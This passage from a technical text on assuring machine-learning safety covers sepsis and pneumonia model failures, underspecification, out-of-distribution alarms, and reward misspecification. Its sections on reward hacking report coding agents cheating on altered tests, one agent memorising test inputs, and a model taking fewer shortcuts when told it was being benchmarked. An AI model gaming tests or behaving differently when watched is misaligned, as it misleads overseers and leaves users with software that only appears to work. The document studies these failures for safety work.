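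Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. It trains on local records and uses labels from Sepsis-3, a consensus clinical definition (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, 2026). Wong, Currey and colleagues evaluated it in live use across 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version.

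| Health system | AUC, version 2 | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Alerted patients who developed sepsis | Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 39% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 44% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 72% | 10% |
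| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 60% | 20% |

The second version is clearly better, but a hospital still can't rely on another's alert threshold. Michigan would catch fewer than 60 per cent of its sepsis cases with Emory's threshold of 37, and Emory would get many more alerts with Michigan's threshold of 14. The changed mix of cases matters here too, as the model did best where most sepsis began in the emergency department. Wong, Currey and colleagues think this is because sepsis that develops later in a hospital stay is harder to predict.

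The figures also somewhat overstate the model's performance because they leave out patients who met the sepsis criteria within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available. The model gives no reliable score without a blood count. If Michigan's count included those patients, the threshold of 14 would catch about 42 per cent of cases instead of 60. Alerts may also bias the figures by prompting doctors to order cultures and antibiotics, which are part of the study's definition of sepsis. The researchers found no change in sepsis rates after the switch, so this effect was probably small. In August 2025 Epic counted 731 hospitals on the new version, while more than 100 health organisations still used the old one.

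### Recognising the hospital instead of the disease

Accurate labels would not have prevented the drop in performance at a new site that Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) reported in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from three US sources. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 per cent of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital, 1.2 per cent of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0 per cent of those from Indiana. A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images together had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those two places, but 0.815 on the Indiana images.

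The AUC of 0.931 on the pooled data was suspicious even without the Indiana result, because the same network scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. AUC measures how often a model ranks a sick patient above a healthy one. In about 73 per cent of the possible pairs in the pooled data, the sick patient was from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from the NIH, so knowing the hospital was enough to rank them correctly. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained to recognise the hospital from the X-ray was right more than 99.9 per cent of the time for both hospitals.

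The researchers then tested this explanation by drawing new training sets from the two hospitals, varying only each hospital's share of the pneumonia cases. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the network did about as well in Indiana as on its own test set. When one hospital's rate was roughly ten times the other's, the network scored higher on its own test set, but the improvement did not carry over to Indiana. This is strong evidence for the explanation because the researchers changed only one thing.

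The study's other comparisons are less clear. Networks trained on one hospital's images did significantly worse at the other hospital but not on the Indiana set, which contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, too few to detect a moderate drop reliably.

### Equal scores, different models

In both cases, someone could in principle have found the fault by examining the data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe a failure that can occur even when the data has no fault. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data. Such models may behave very differently elsewhere.

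One of their illustrations is a simple epidemic model. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate per day and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts can be used to estimate this growth rate, but not $\beta$ and $D$ separately. For example, $\beta = 0.3$ with $D = 10$ and $\beta = 0.7$ with $D = 2$ both give growth of 0.2 a day, so they fit the early data equally well. But in the standard equations, the share of the population infectious at once peaks at 30 per cent with the first pair and below 5 per cent with the second.

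Large networks have millions of such undetermined quantities. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on the same ImageNet data, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting values and other chance elements of training. The copies averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy on the ordinary test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test images, they averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary test was a poor predictor of its score on damaged images.

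The same pattern appeared in a model that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. Ten copies of the model varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. Two of the copies had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one. Only 287 images came from the new camera, but the small sample alone is unlikely to explain the extra variation (p = 0.007).

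In a safety case, evidence from a stress test applies only to the particular copy of the model that engineers tested. Retraining the model on the same data with a new seed can change its behaviour in fog or on a new camera without changing its headline accuracy. Because copies differ in this way, engineers can train many and keep one that handles the stress tests well, usually with little loss of ordinary accuracy. They would then need fresh stress tests to confirm the choice.

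### Evidence that would have exposed the failures

Under AMLAS, developers write requirements for four properties of their data before they collect any:

- **Relevance:** the data must match the intended place of use. For a diagnostic model meant for British hospitals, the X-rays should come from the types of machine those hospitals have.
- **Accuracy:** the labels must be right and mean what the safety requirement needs. For a detector that must locate pedestrians to within 50 centimetres, annotators might mark the part of each person closest to the road.
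- **Balance:** the data must have a suitable distribution over the features that matter. The guidance criticises a DeepMind model for predicting acute kidney failure because 93.6 per cent of the patients in its training data were men.
- **Completeness:** the data must cover the ways in which conditions vary. With 43 road signs, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction, there are 16,856 combinations to check.

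An accuracy requirement could have caught the billing codes in the sepsis model. A balance requirement could have caught the pneumonia problem, but only if someone had checked the balance within each hospital, because equal numbers of sick and healthy patients overall would not have been enough. Completeness soon requires a very large dataset. A hundred images of each road-sign combination would come to 1.7 million, and they would cover only the kinds of variation that someone had listed.

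None of these requirements would have revealed underspecification, because all 50 copies of ResNet-50 were trained on the same data. To find it, engineers have to test the finished model, and D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of test. A stratified test reports results separately for each subgroup. A shifted test uses data from a different source, such as another camera or hospital. A contrastive test changes one thing about an input and checks whether the output changes when it shouldn't. For the pneumonia network, engineers could copy the left-or-right marker from one hospital's X-rays onto another's. A change in the predicted risk would show that the network was using the marker.

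The tests work best in combination. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* (2026), a review, describes a pancreatic cancer detector with AUCs of 0.997 and 0.999 on two Taiwanese test sets and 0.920 on American patients. A buyer who saw only the overall figure of 0.920 might well accept it, and could miss that the share of tumours under 2 centimetres that the model detected fell from 92.1 to 63.1 per cent. Subgroup results need enough cases, however. When D'Amour and colleagues split a skin-disease test set by skin type, one of the darker types had only 109 images, too few for a reliable result.

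Developers often don't test their models on external data. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* (2026) found such tests in only 18.8 per cent of studies. Scores on external data were typically lower than on internal data.

### Alarms for unfamiliar inputs

For shifts that engineers can't anticipate, the National Academies committee relies on an alarm for unfamiliar inputs. Researchers call the technique out-of-distribution detection. One common method uses the model's own confidence:

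$$s_{\text{conf}}(x) = \max_k \; p_\theta(y = k \mid x)$$

Here $p_\theta(y = k \mid x)$ is the probability that the model assigns to category $k$, and a low maximum triggers the alarm. Another common method uses the network's features, the list of numbers $e(x)$ that it computes just before choosing a category. It measures how far they are from the average features $\mu_c$ of the nearest category $c$:

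$$d(x) = \min_c \; (e(x) - \mu_c)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} (e(x) - \mu_c)$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how the features normally vary, so the same deviation adds more to the distance in a feature that is usually stable. A large distance triggers the alarm.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither a model's confidence nor an input's distance from the training data measures whether the input belongs to any category the model knows. Low confidence means that the model can't decide between those categories. A network trained to tell cats from dogs may confidently call an aeroplane a dog if the aeroplane has whatever feature the network uses to tell dogs from cats. Distance fails because the network learns only the features its task requires. The researchers trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, so it never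 needed to tell cats from dogs. When they showed it dogs, the distance method separated them from familiar images with an AUC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

They also tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet, setting the alarm to accept 95 per cent of familiar images. Confidence-based methods then also accepted more than 60 per cent of unfamiliar images. This setting would also be impractical in a car, because a camera recording 30 frames a second would produce an average of one or two false alarms every second.

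The usual remedies only partly help. Developers can add an "anything else" category and train the network on examples of it. Li, Lu and colleagues did this for a network that recognised keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. The network put bottles and cans in the extra category but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. Developers can also train a network to be unsure about a large set of unrelated images. In one experiment, this improved detection on most benchmarks but reduced accuracy by more than 10 per cent on familiar objects in altered images, which a safe component should recognise.

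An alarm for unfamiliar inputs is also poor at detecting a model's mistakes. A network can miss a faded sign, for example, even though it is a familiar object. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods tuned for unfamiliar inputs did poorly at catching the model's errors. Such an alarm can still be useful if the safety case relies on it only for the kinds of unfamiliar input that engineers have tested.

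### Do broader data and larger models solve the problem?

These failures may come from small models trained on narrow data, in which case a model trained on images from everywhere would seldom meet anything new. There is good evidence for this. *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions* (2026), a review of AI in gynaecological cancer, describes ultrasound models trained on 17,119 images from 20 centres in eight countries. They performed well across centres, scanners and patient ages, and outperformed expert examiners. Even in the pneumonia study, the network trained on two hospitals had a higher AUC in Indiana (0.815) than the networks trained on only one of them (0.725 and 0.756), although with only 39 cases the difference could be due to chance. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2025), a systematic review, reports that synthetic images also helped,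 raising one model's external AUC from 0.836 to 0.933.

Large models have also closed much of the gap with people on distorted images. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, found that popular stress tests had become too easy because web image collections already contain blur, snow and compression faults. They designed six artificial distortions, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures, and tested 58 vision models and 19 people on them. The best models matched or beat the best people. But the models' scores varied far more than on older tests, so a high score on the older tests was not enough to identify the robust models.

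Pathology is a harder test of the reply, because developers there already use large models pretrained on slides from many hospitals. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong et al., 2025) found that all the models it examined strongly encoded which medical centre a slide came from, through differences in staining and similar details. When the models misclassified a cancer, it was often because the slide resembled slides of other cancers from the same centre. The much smaller pneumonia models had the same problem seven years earlier. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites a later comparison of 20 pathology models in which those trained on more data tended to be more robust. None was fully robust, and correcting for stain and centre did not eliminate the drop in performance between hospitals.

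Scale also has a limited effect on alarms for unfamiliar inputs. Li, Lu and colleagues gave a simple classifier the features of a very large model pretrained on internet data, along with examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage no real alarm would have. Its AUC on a difficult benchmark was still more than 5 points short of perfect. Engineers often compress a network by storing its parameters at lower precision so that it fits on a small chip, which can make pretraining on more data less useful. *Understanding vision transformer robustness through the lens of out-of-distribution detection* (2026) compares two versions of one network, one of which was pretrained on a larger image collection. That version was 3.3 percentage points worse than the other at detecting unfamiliar images at full precision, and 10.5 points worse at 4-bit precision. Engineers should therefore test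 the alarm on the compressed network that will run in the vehicle.

Current general-purpose models still fail in places where people wouldn't expect it. *HumanSightBench* (2026) tested models that process both images and text on 2,876 short visual questions that people find easy, including counting and tracking tasks, and found consistent weaknesses. Validation can miss such weaknesses because engineers tend to write stress tests around what they themselves find difficult, such as fog or darkness.

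Broader data and larger models make coverage gaps rarer, and developers who can get them should use them. But they don't fix a label that measures the wrong thing, as in the first sepsis model, or show where a hospital should set its threshold. To set the threshold, the hospital needs a few months of its own patients' records, with verified outcomes.

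## How can one tell whether a reward states the right goal?

The first Epic sepsis model was trained on labels that recorded when clinicians acted instead of when patients fell ill. A reward can misstate its designers' goal in the same way, and the fault is harder to find because engineers usually judge a policy by its return, which they calculate from that same reward.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained policies to control cars joining a simulated motorway. The goal was a short average commute, but the reward measured average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their own cars on the slip road so that nobody on the motorway had to slow down. Suppose one of ten cars is waiting to merge. If it merges and all ten travel at 17 metres per second, the average speed is 17. If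 it stops and the other nine travel at 20, the average is 18, so the reward is higher even though the stopped car never completes its commute.

A proxy is a reward that stands in for the real goal. Let $\hat{J}(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ under the proxy, and $J(\pi)$ its expected return under the true reward, which scores every outcome as the designers intend. A perfect optimiser finds the policy with the highest possible $\hat{J}$. That policy may still have a low $J$, but measuring $\hat{J}$ cannot reveal this, and more test drives only make the estimate of $\hat{J}$ more precise. Such a policy passes verification against its reward but fails validation. To discover the failure, engineers need evidence from outside the reward, such as commute times or the judgement of people watching the cars.

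### When can optimising a proxy do harm?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. A proxy and a true reward are hackable, relative to a set of policies $\Pi$, if $\Pi$ contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$\hat{J}(\pi) < \hat{J}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi) > J(\pi')$$

Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then improves the score but worsens the real outcome. If no such pair of policies exists, the two rewards are unhackable.

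Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot's policy is a fixed list of rooms, because the one missing room, the kitchen, is worth no more to the owner than either room the proxy includes.

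That changes if the robot may act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, on half of all days, earns an average of 0.5 under both rewards. A robot that cleans only the kitchen, every day, earns 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

A reward is trivial if it gives every policy the same return, and two rewards are equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the set of policies $\Pi$ contains an open set, meaning a policy together with all small adjustments to its action probabilities, then any two non-trivial rewards that are unhackable with respect to each other are also equivalent. So if neither reward is trivial, a proxy that simplifies the true reward in a way that changes the ranking is hackable.

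The reason is that expected return is a weighted sum:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{x,u} R(x,u)\, F^{\pi}(x,u)$$

Here $F^{\pi}(x,u)$ is the discounted number of times that the policy takes action $u$ in state $x$. We can treat each policy as a point with these counts as coordinates, and each reward as a direction in which the return increases. If one reward points north and another north-east, a step to the west-north-west raises the first return and lowers the second. When small steps in every direction are possible, only rewards that point the same way avoid such conflicts. The conflicts remain even if we consider only policies that are close to the best, because that set also contains an open set, within which small steps in every direction are possible.

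For a finite set of policies, however, there is usually a non-trivial unhackable proxy that isn't equivalent to the true reward. The original theorem required only that two policies have different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this and requires that the counts do not all lie on one line. The case of exactly two policies shows why the correction is needed. If the true reward ranks one above the other, a non-trivial proxy either ranks them the same way, which makes it equivalent, or reverses them, which makes it hackable. Even the corrected theorem establishes only that an unhackable proxy exists, not that the engineers have written one down.

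The definition is strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. It counts any misranked pair, including pairs that training would never encounter, so a hackable reward need not lead to hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a looser definition by Laidlaw and colleagues. In this version, a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy is hackable if the policy that maximises the proxy does worse on the true reward than the reference policy. This suits a safety case better, because engineers often have an existing controller or human drivers to compare with, but they must still measure the true outcome.

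### Stronger optimisers and sudden failures

Pan and colleagues tested what happens as the optimiser gets stronger. They wrote nine faulty proxies for four simulated tasks: road traffic, pandemic restrictions, insulin doses for a diabetic patient and the Atari game Riverraid. Some proxies were misweighted, meaning they measured the right things but gave them the wrong relative importance. Others had what Pan and colleagues call an ontological fault, because they used the wrong quantity to represent a concept, such as speed in place of commute time. One had a fault of scope because it measured traffic speed only near the merge.

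The researchers then varied the size of the networks by factors of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task. With five of the nine proxies, larger networks got a lower true reward. In four of those five, the true reward dropped abruptly at some size as the policy switched to a different kind of behaviour, such as stopping on the slip road. Testing only the smaller networks would have given little warning of this. The five proxies were one of the four misweighted ones, three of the four ontological ones and the only one with a fault of scope. Nine cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest checking what a reward measures before fine-tuning its weights.

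Longer training and finer control mattered as well as size. In Riverraid, longer training with a proxy that underpenalised jerky movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it. In the traffic task, finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward but left the proxy score about the same.

A proxy that correlates with the real goal can still be hacked, because the correlation describes the situations that the current policy gets into, and further training changes those situations. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, the proxies nearly always correlated with the real goal over 30 runs of a given policy, and hacking still happened. Only the speed proxy at the merge had a negative correlation.

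Their count of five depends on what they chose as the true reward. In the insulin task, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the "true" reward was the cost of treatment. Larger networks reduced the risk but used more insulin. At the study's prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, preventing one visit saves money only if it takes fewer than about 4,200 extra units. Many doctors would call the health measure the true goal and cost the distraction. People have to decide whose interests a reward should serve before they can judge whether it is wrong.

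Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies without the true reward, by comparing each policy's actions with those of a trusted policy. The best AUC was 0.889, but each of the three detectors whose scores they reported fell below 0.6 on at least one task. Detectors like these can support other evidence but can't replace it.

### Do more capable systems exploit rewards more?

The best recent evidence comes from AI agents that write software. Developers train them by reinforcement, often rewarding them for passing tests, which is a proxy for writing working software. Although these agents don't drive cars, it is easy to count how often they cheat to pass the tests.

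*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered tests to contradict the written instructions, so that an agent could pass only by cheating, that is, by breaking the instructions. More capable models generally cheated more, but newer Claude models from Anthropic cheated less than an older one. OpenAI's GPT-5, which did best on the ordinary tasks, cheated on 76 per cent of one set of realistic tasks and 54 per cent of another. Letting the agent stop and ask for human help cut GPT-5's rate on the second set from 54 to 9 per cent.

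A model's training seems to affect how often it exploits loopholes as much as its ability does. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, compared two models from DeepSeek that started from the same pretrained network. The one whose further training relied on reinforcement learning exploited loopholes in 13.9 per cent of runs, and the other in 0.6 per cent. Their further training also differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap. Closing the loopholes, for instance by removing access to the grader's files, cut exploits by 88 per cent without reducing success at the tasks.

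Controlled studies differ on whether larger models hack their rewards more. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters ended up hacking its reward 8 per cent of the time, while models with 7 to 8 billion did so 45 to 50 per cent of the time. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a weak automatic grader and found that the undeserved share of newly awarded credit rose by about 25 percentage points during training, whether the model had 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studied models that handle both images and text, larger models hacked less, but the largest still had a hacking rate of 11.9 per cent with an improved reward.

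*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) also found that stronger models did better. Agents built 30 programs, from a small file reader to an operating system kernel. Visible tests checked each feature separately, and hidden tests checked the features in combination. Nearly all agents passed the visible tests, but weaker models failed more of the hidden ones. At the bad end of the range (the 90th percentile), the gap between visible and hidden test results grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size. Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking, which seems too broad. One agent did memorise the test inputs in a 2,900-line table, but a weak model can also fail the hidden tests because it made mistakes in an honest attempt.

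These results are compatible if an agent tends to exploit its reward when it can find a shortcut but not an honest solution. Greater ability makes both easier to find. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), most of the five models tested hacked more on harder tasks. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, found that nearly every leading model tried to find existing answers to some problems, mostly the hardest ones, even though the test environment contained none. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review, declines to infer a general effect of scale from comparisons between models, which seems right.

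The newest models can have very low rates of cheating. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, in tests of 20 models by the safety company Gray Swan, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 8.0 per cent for the newer Gemini 4 Neon. But a model that rarely cheats in tests may cheat more often in use. In a tentative study, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task telling Anthropic's Fable 5.2 that the task was part of a benchmark. The share of runs with a shortcut fell from 34 to 7 per cent. For the previous version, the same line made almost no difference (57 per cent without it and 53 per cent with it).

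### Checking a reward before training

Engineers can find many faults by examining the reward. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) proposed eight checks in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* and applied them to 19 published papers on self-driving cars, ten of which they studied closely. Failing any of the first four checks means the reward has a fault, while failing any of the last four is a warning.

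| Check | What to look for | Finding or example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Pay for a way of driving instead of for its outcome | 13 of 19 papers paid for driving habits, such as keeping to the centre of the lane |
| Order of preference | A higher return for a trip that people agree is worse | 7 of 9 rewards ranked a crash halfway above staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | A crash rate that people would not accept | None of 9 required safer driving than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old's |
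| Learnable loopholes | A bad habit in trained policies that raises their return | A racing car stayed in the middle of the track instead of taking the best line |
| Missing attributes | An outcome that matters but has no effect on the return | If comfort is missing, violent braking costs nothing |
| Redundant attributes | The same harm counted twice | A collision penalty and a repair bill both count damage to the car |
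| Trial-and-error design | Weights adjusted until the trained policy looks good | All 8 design processes that researchers disclosed |
| Incomplete description | No statement of the discount factor, time step or end conditions | 9 of 10 papers left out part of the specification |

Checking whether a reward ranks outcomes in the right order takes only arithmetic. Suppose a reward gives 300 points for progress over a whole trip and subtracts 100 for a crash. A car that crashes halfway has a return of 150 − 100 = 50, which is higher than the 0 points for staying parked. This mistake is easy to miss when the reward has many small terms.

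A reward can pass that check and still tolerate far too much risk. Take a reward of +10 for a finished trip, −100 for a crash and 0 for staying parked, which puts the three outcomes in the right order. Knox and colleagues' indifference test finds the crash probability $q$ at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

$$10(1-q) - 100q = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = \frac{10}{110} = \frac{1}{11}$$

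The reward favours driving unless more than one trip in 11 ends in a crash. At that rate, there are ten finished trips for every crash, plus half a trip if crashes happen halfway on average. With trips of 10 km, that is one crash every 105 km. If the public wanted at least 500,000 km between crashes, the penalty would have to be about 500,000 points instead of 100.

The most cautious of the nine published rewards would still favour driving with a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' estimate for drunk teenagers. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where crashes matter less.)

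This threshold is not the crash rate that training would produce, since a policy that crashes less earns more if other things are equal, though they seldom are. Suppose the same reward adds 2 points for arriving early. A careful policy that crashes once in 1,000 trips and never arrives early has an expected return of 9.89. A fast policy that crashes once in 100 trips and arrives early on all the rest has a higher expected return, 10.88, despite crashing ten times as often.

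Discounting also changes the threshold. Suppose the trip lasts 20 seconds, the policy makes ten decisions a second, and $\gamma = 0.99$. The +10 at the end is worth only 1.34 at the start, while a crash halfway is worth −36.6. The threshold moves from one crash in 11 trips to one in about 28. Choosing a discount factor to make training easier therefore also changes how much crash risk is acceptable under the reward, which is one reason to record the factor.

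Designers have a practical reason to keep crash penalties small. An untrained agent crashes constantly, so with a realistic penalty it may learn to stay parked. Knox and colleagues answer that engineers can start from a better policy, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. Both methods help the agent learn without changing the reward that defines the task.

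They also suggest expressing every outcome in money, so that nobody has to invent weights. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If a trip is worth $20 and a crash kills one person, the indifference point is one fatal crash in about 580,000 trips. The public can at least debate that figure, unlike a weight that someone tuned until the car drove nicely. But money doesn't settle everything. A car that always stops halfway makes the same average progress as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, but most passengers would much prefer the second.

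### Reward shaping

A car rewarded only on arrival may never arrive by chance, and then it has nothing to learn from. Reward shaping adds smaller rewards along the way, but these can easily teach the wrong behaviour. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) describes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for riding towards its goal. It learned to circle near its starting point, because riding away from the goal carried no penalty.

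The same thing can happen to a delivery robot that starts 3 metres from its goal. It gets 10 points for arriving and 1 point for each metre it moves closer, with no penalty for moving away. Going straight to the goal earns 13 points. Alternating one metre forward and one metre back for 100 steps earns 50 points without delivering the parcel.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer assigns each state $x$ a number $\Phi(x)$, its potential, and adds to the reward for moving from $x$ to $x'$ the amount

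$$F(x, x') = \gamma\,\Phi(x') - \Phi(x)$$

Over an episode, the discounted sum of these additions collapses, because each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(x_t, x_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi(x_T) - \Phi(x_0)$$

If the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, only $-\Phi(x_0)$ remains. This term depends on the starting state and not on the policy, so the best policy stays the best. For the delivery robot, let the potential be minus the distance to the goal, with $\gamma = 1$. The robot then earns 1 point for each metre closer and loses 1 for each metre away, so rolling back and forth earns no net reward. Ng and colleagues also proved that this form is necessary, because any other shaping of this kind can change the best policy in some environment.

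The condition about endings matters for safety. For example, the potential might rise from 0 at the start of a trip to 50 at the destination. If a crash halfway ends the episode and the designer forgot to set the crashed car's potential to zero, the car keeps the 25 points it earned by getting that far.

None of the eight closely studied papers that used shaping separated it from the true reward, and none discussed a guarantee that shaping would leave the goal unchanged. One penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from someone behaving erratically at the roadside. Potential-based shaping would not have changed the goal, but it would also have preserved any mistake in it, such as a reward under which one crash in 11 trips is acceptable.

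### The choice of loss is also a specification

In supervised learning, the loss function puts a price on each kind of error. Let $p$ be the probability that a pedestrian is in the road, $C_m$ the cost of missing one and $C_f$ the cost of braking for nobody. Braking has the lower expected cost when

$$p\,C_m > (1-p)\,C_f, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{C_f}{C_f + C_m}$$

If the two errors are equally harmful, the car should brake when $p$ is above 50 per cent. If a miss is 100 times as harmful as the other error, the car should brake when $p$ is above 1 in 101, or just under 1 per cent. Using a loss that counts all errors equally amounts to judging them equally harmful, even if nobody intended that.

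The same applies to a network that estimates distances. Training with squared error pushes its estimate towards the average of the plausible distances, and absolute error pushes it towards the median. Both treat overestimates and underestimates alike, although overestimating the distance to a pedestrian is much more dangerous. If each metre of overestimate is nine times as bad as a metre of underestimate, the best estimate is the one with only a 10 per cent chance of exceeding the true distance.

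Knox and colleagues note that their checks also apply to cost functions and performance metrics. But a bad loss is usually easier to repair than a bad reward. If a detector reports calibrated probabilities, engineers can change the braking threshold without retraining the detector. A policy with the wrong reward can also steer towards situations that the reward scores wrongly, whereas a detector with the wrong loss makes poor trade-offs only on the images it is given.

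### Rewards learned from human judgements

When nobody can write the reward down, developers can train a model to predict it. People compare two outcomes, $A$ and $B$, and the reward model $r$ learns scores that explain their choices, usually through the formula

$$\Pr(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

A difference of 2 points, for instance, means that people should choose the higher-scoring outcome 88 per cent of the time.

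Comparisons like these provide little information about risk. If everybody prefers a parked car to a crash, developers can infer that the gap between the two scores is large, but not whether it is 100 points or 500,000, and the indifference test requires that number. They would have to ask people about gambles, such as whether they would accept one crash in a million trips, and then check that the learned scores agree with their answers.

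A reward model is a supervised model, so held-out comparisons can measure its accuracy. But this measure can miss errors that matter in training, because training searches for outcomes with high scores. Suppose the model greatly overrates one outcome in 1,000 and is right about the rest. It would be 99.9 per cent accurate on random outcomes. But a search through 10,000 random candidates would almost certainly include an overrated one, which would then be selected for its high score.

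One remedy is to test the reward model on outcomes designed to fool it. *HARVE* (2026) gave eight open reward models for text pairs of answers, one good and one that exploited a typical weakness of such models. Depending on the model, the good answer scored higher in an average of 68 to 84 per cent of pairs. Some models did worse than chance on particular weaknesses, and one chose correctly only 21 per cent of the time when the bad answer had its expressions of uncertainty removed. The largest model, with 20 billion parameters, did worse than several smaller ones in most categories.

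Such tests cover only the tricks that someone has thought of. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes an OpenAI reward model that gave higher scores to answers mentioning goblins and similar creatures. Models trained with this reward model mentioned such creatures more often, and OpenAI used some of those answers to train new models, which strengthened the habit. An equally arbitrary preference in a braking policy, such as one for stopping slightly late, would be harmful and harder to spot than the goblins.

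Developers can also check whether further training has started to make the system worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that Gao and colleagues did this in 2023, using a fixed "gold" model in place of human judges. As training moved the policy away from its starting point, the gold score first rose and then fell. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) turns this pattern into a test that looks for training steps where the proxy score rises while independently assessed performance falls. The test misses exploits that were present from the start and those that raise the score without changing the quality of the work. It also needs a measure of performance that doesn't share the reward model's errors, which in a safety-critical system means measured outcomes or careful human review.

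Knox and colleagues consider it unacceptable to trust a learned reward blindly in driving, and suggest their own checks as a partial test. Because learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, Skalse and colleagues recommend using them only to train a policy in a safe, controlled setting, and validating that policy before deployment.

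## What evidence shows that a policy trained by reinforcement is safe?

Training can produce an unsafe policy even when the reward is based on the right goal. Engineers have to judge a policy over whole episodes, because an action that is harmless by itself can be part of a dangerous sequence. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a small wheeled vehicle that carries goods past hazardous zones, such as areas with radiation or strong magnetic fields. One time step inside a zone does no harm, but 20 or more over a mission could well damage the goods. No single action breaks that limit, so engineers can't check the policy by comparing each action with a correct answer, as they would check a detector's labels.

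The evidence also has to be independent of the reward. A return combines progress, delay and damage into one number, so faster progress can offset more damage. Imrie and colleagues use the reward mainly to check whether training is still improving the policy. They judge safety by counting the events identified in the hazard analysis, such as collisions and steps inside the zones. These counts can also expose reward hacking.

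### Capping the average cost

Instead of subtracting harm from the reward, engineers can measure it as a separate cost, $C(x,u)$, and cap it. This gives a constrained Markov decision process:

$$\max_\theta \; J_R(\pi_\theta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} C(x_t,u_t)\right] \le d$$

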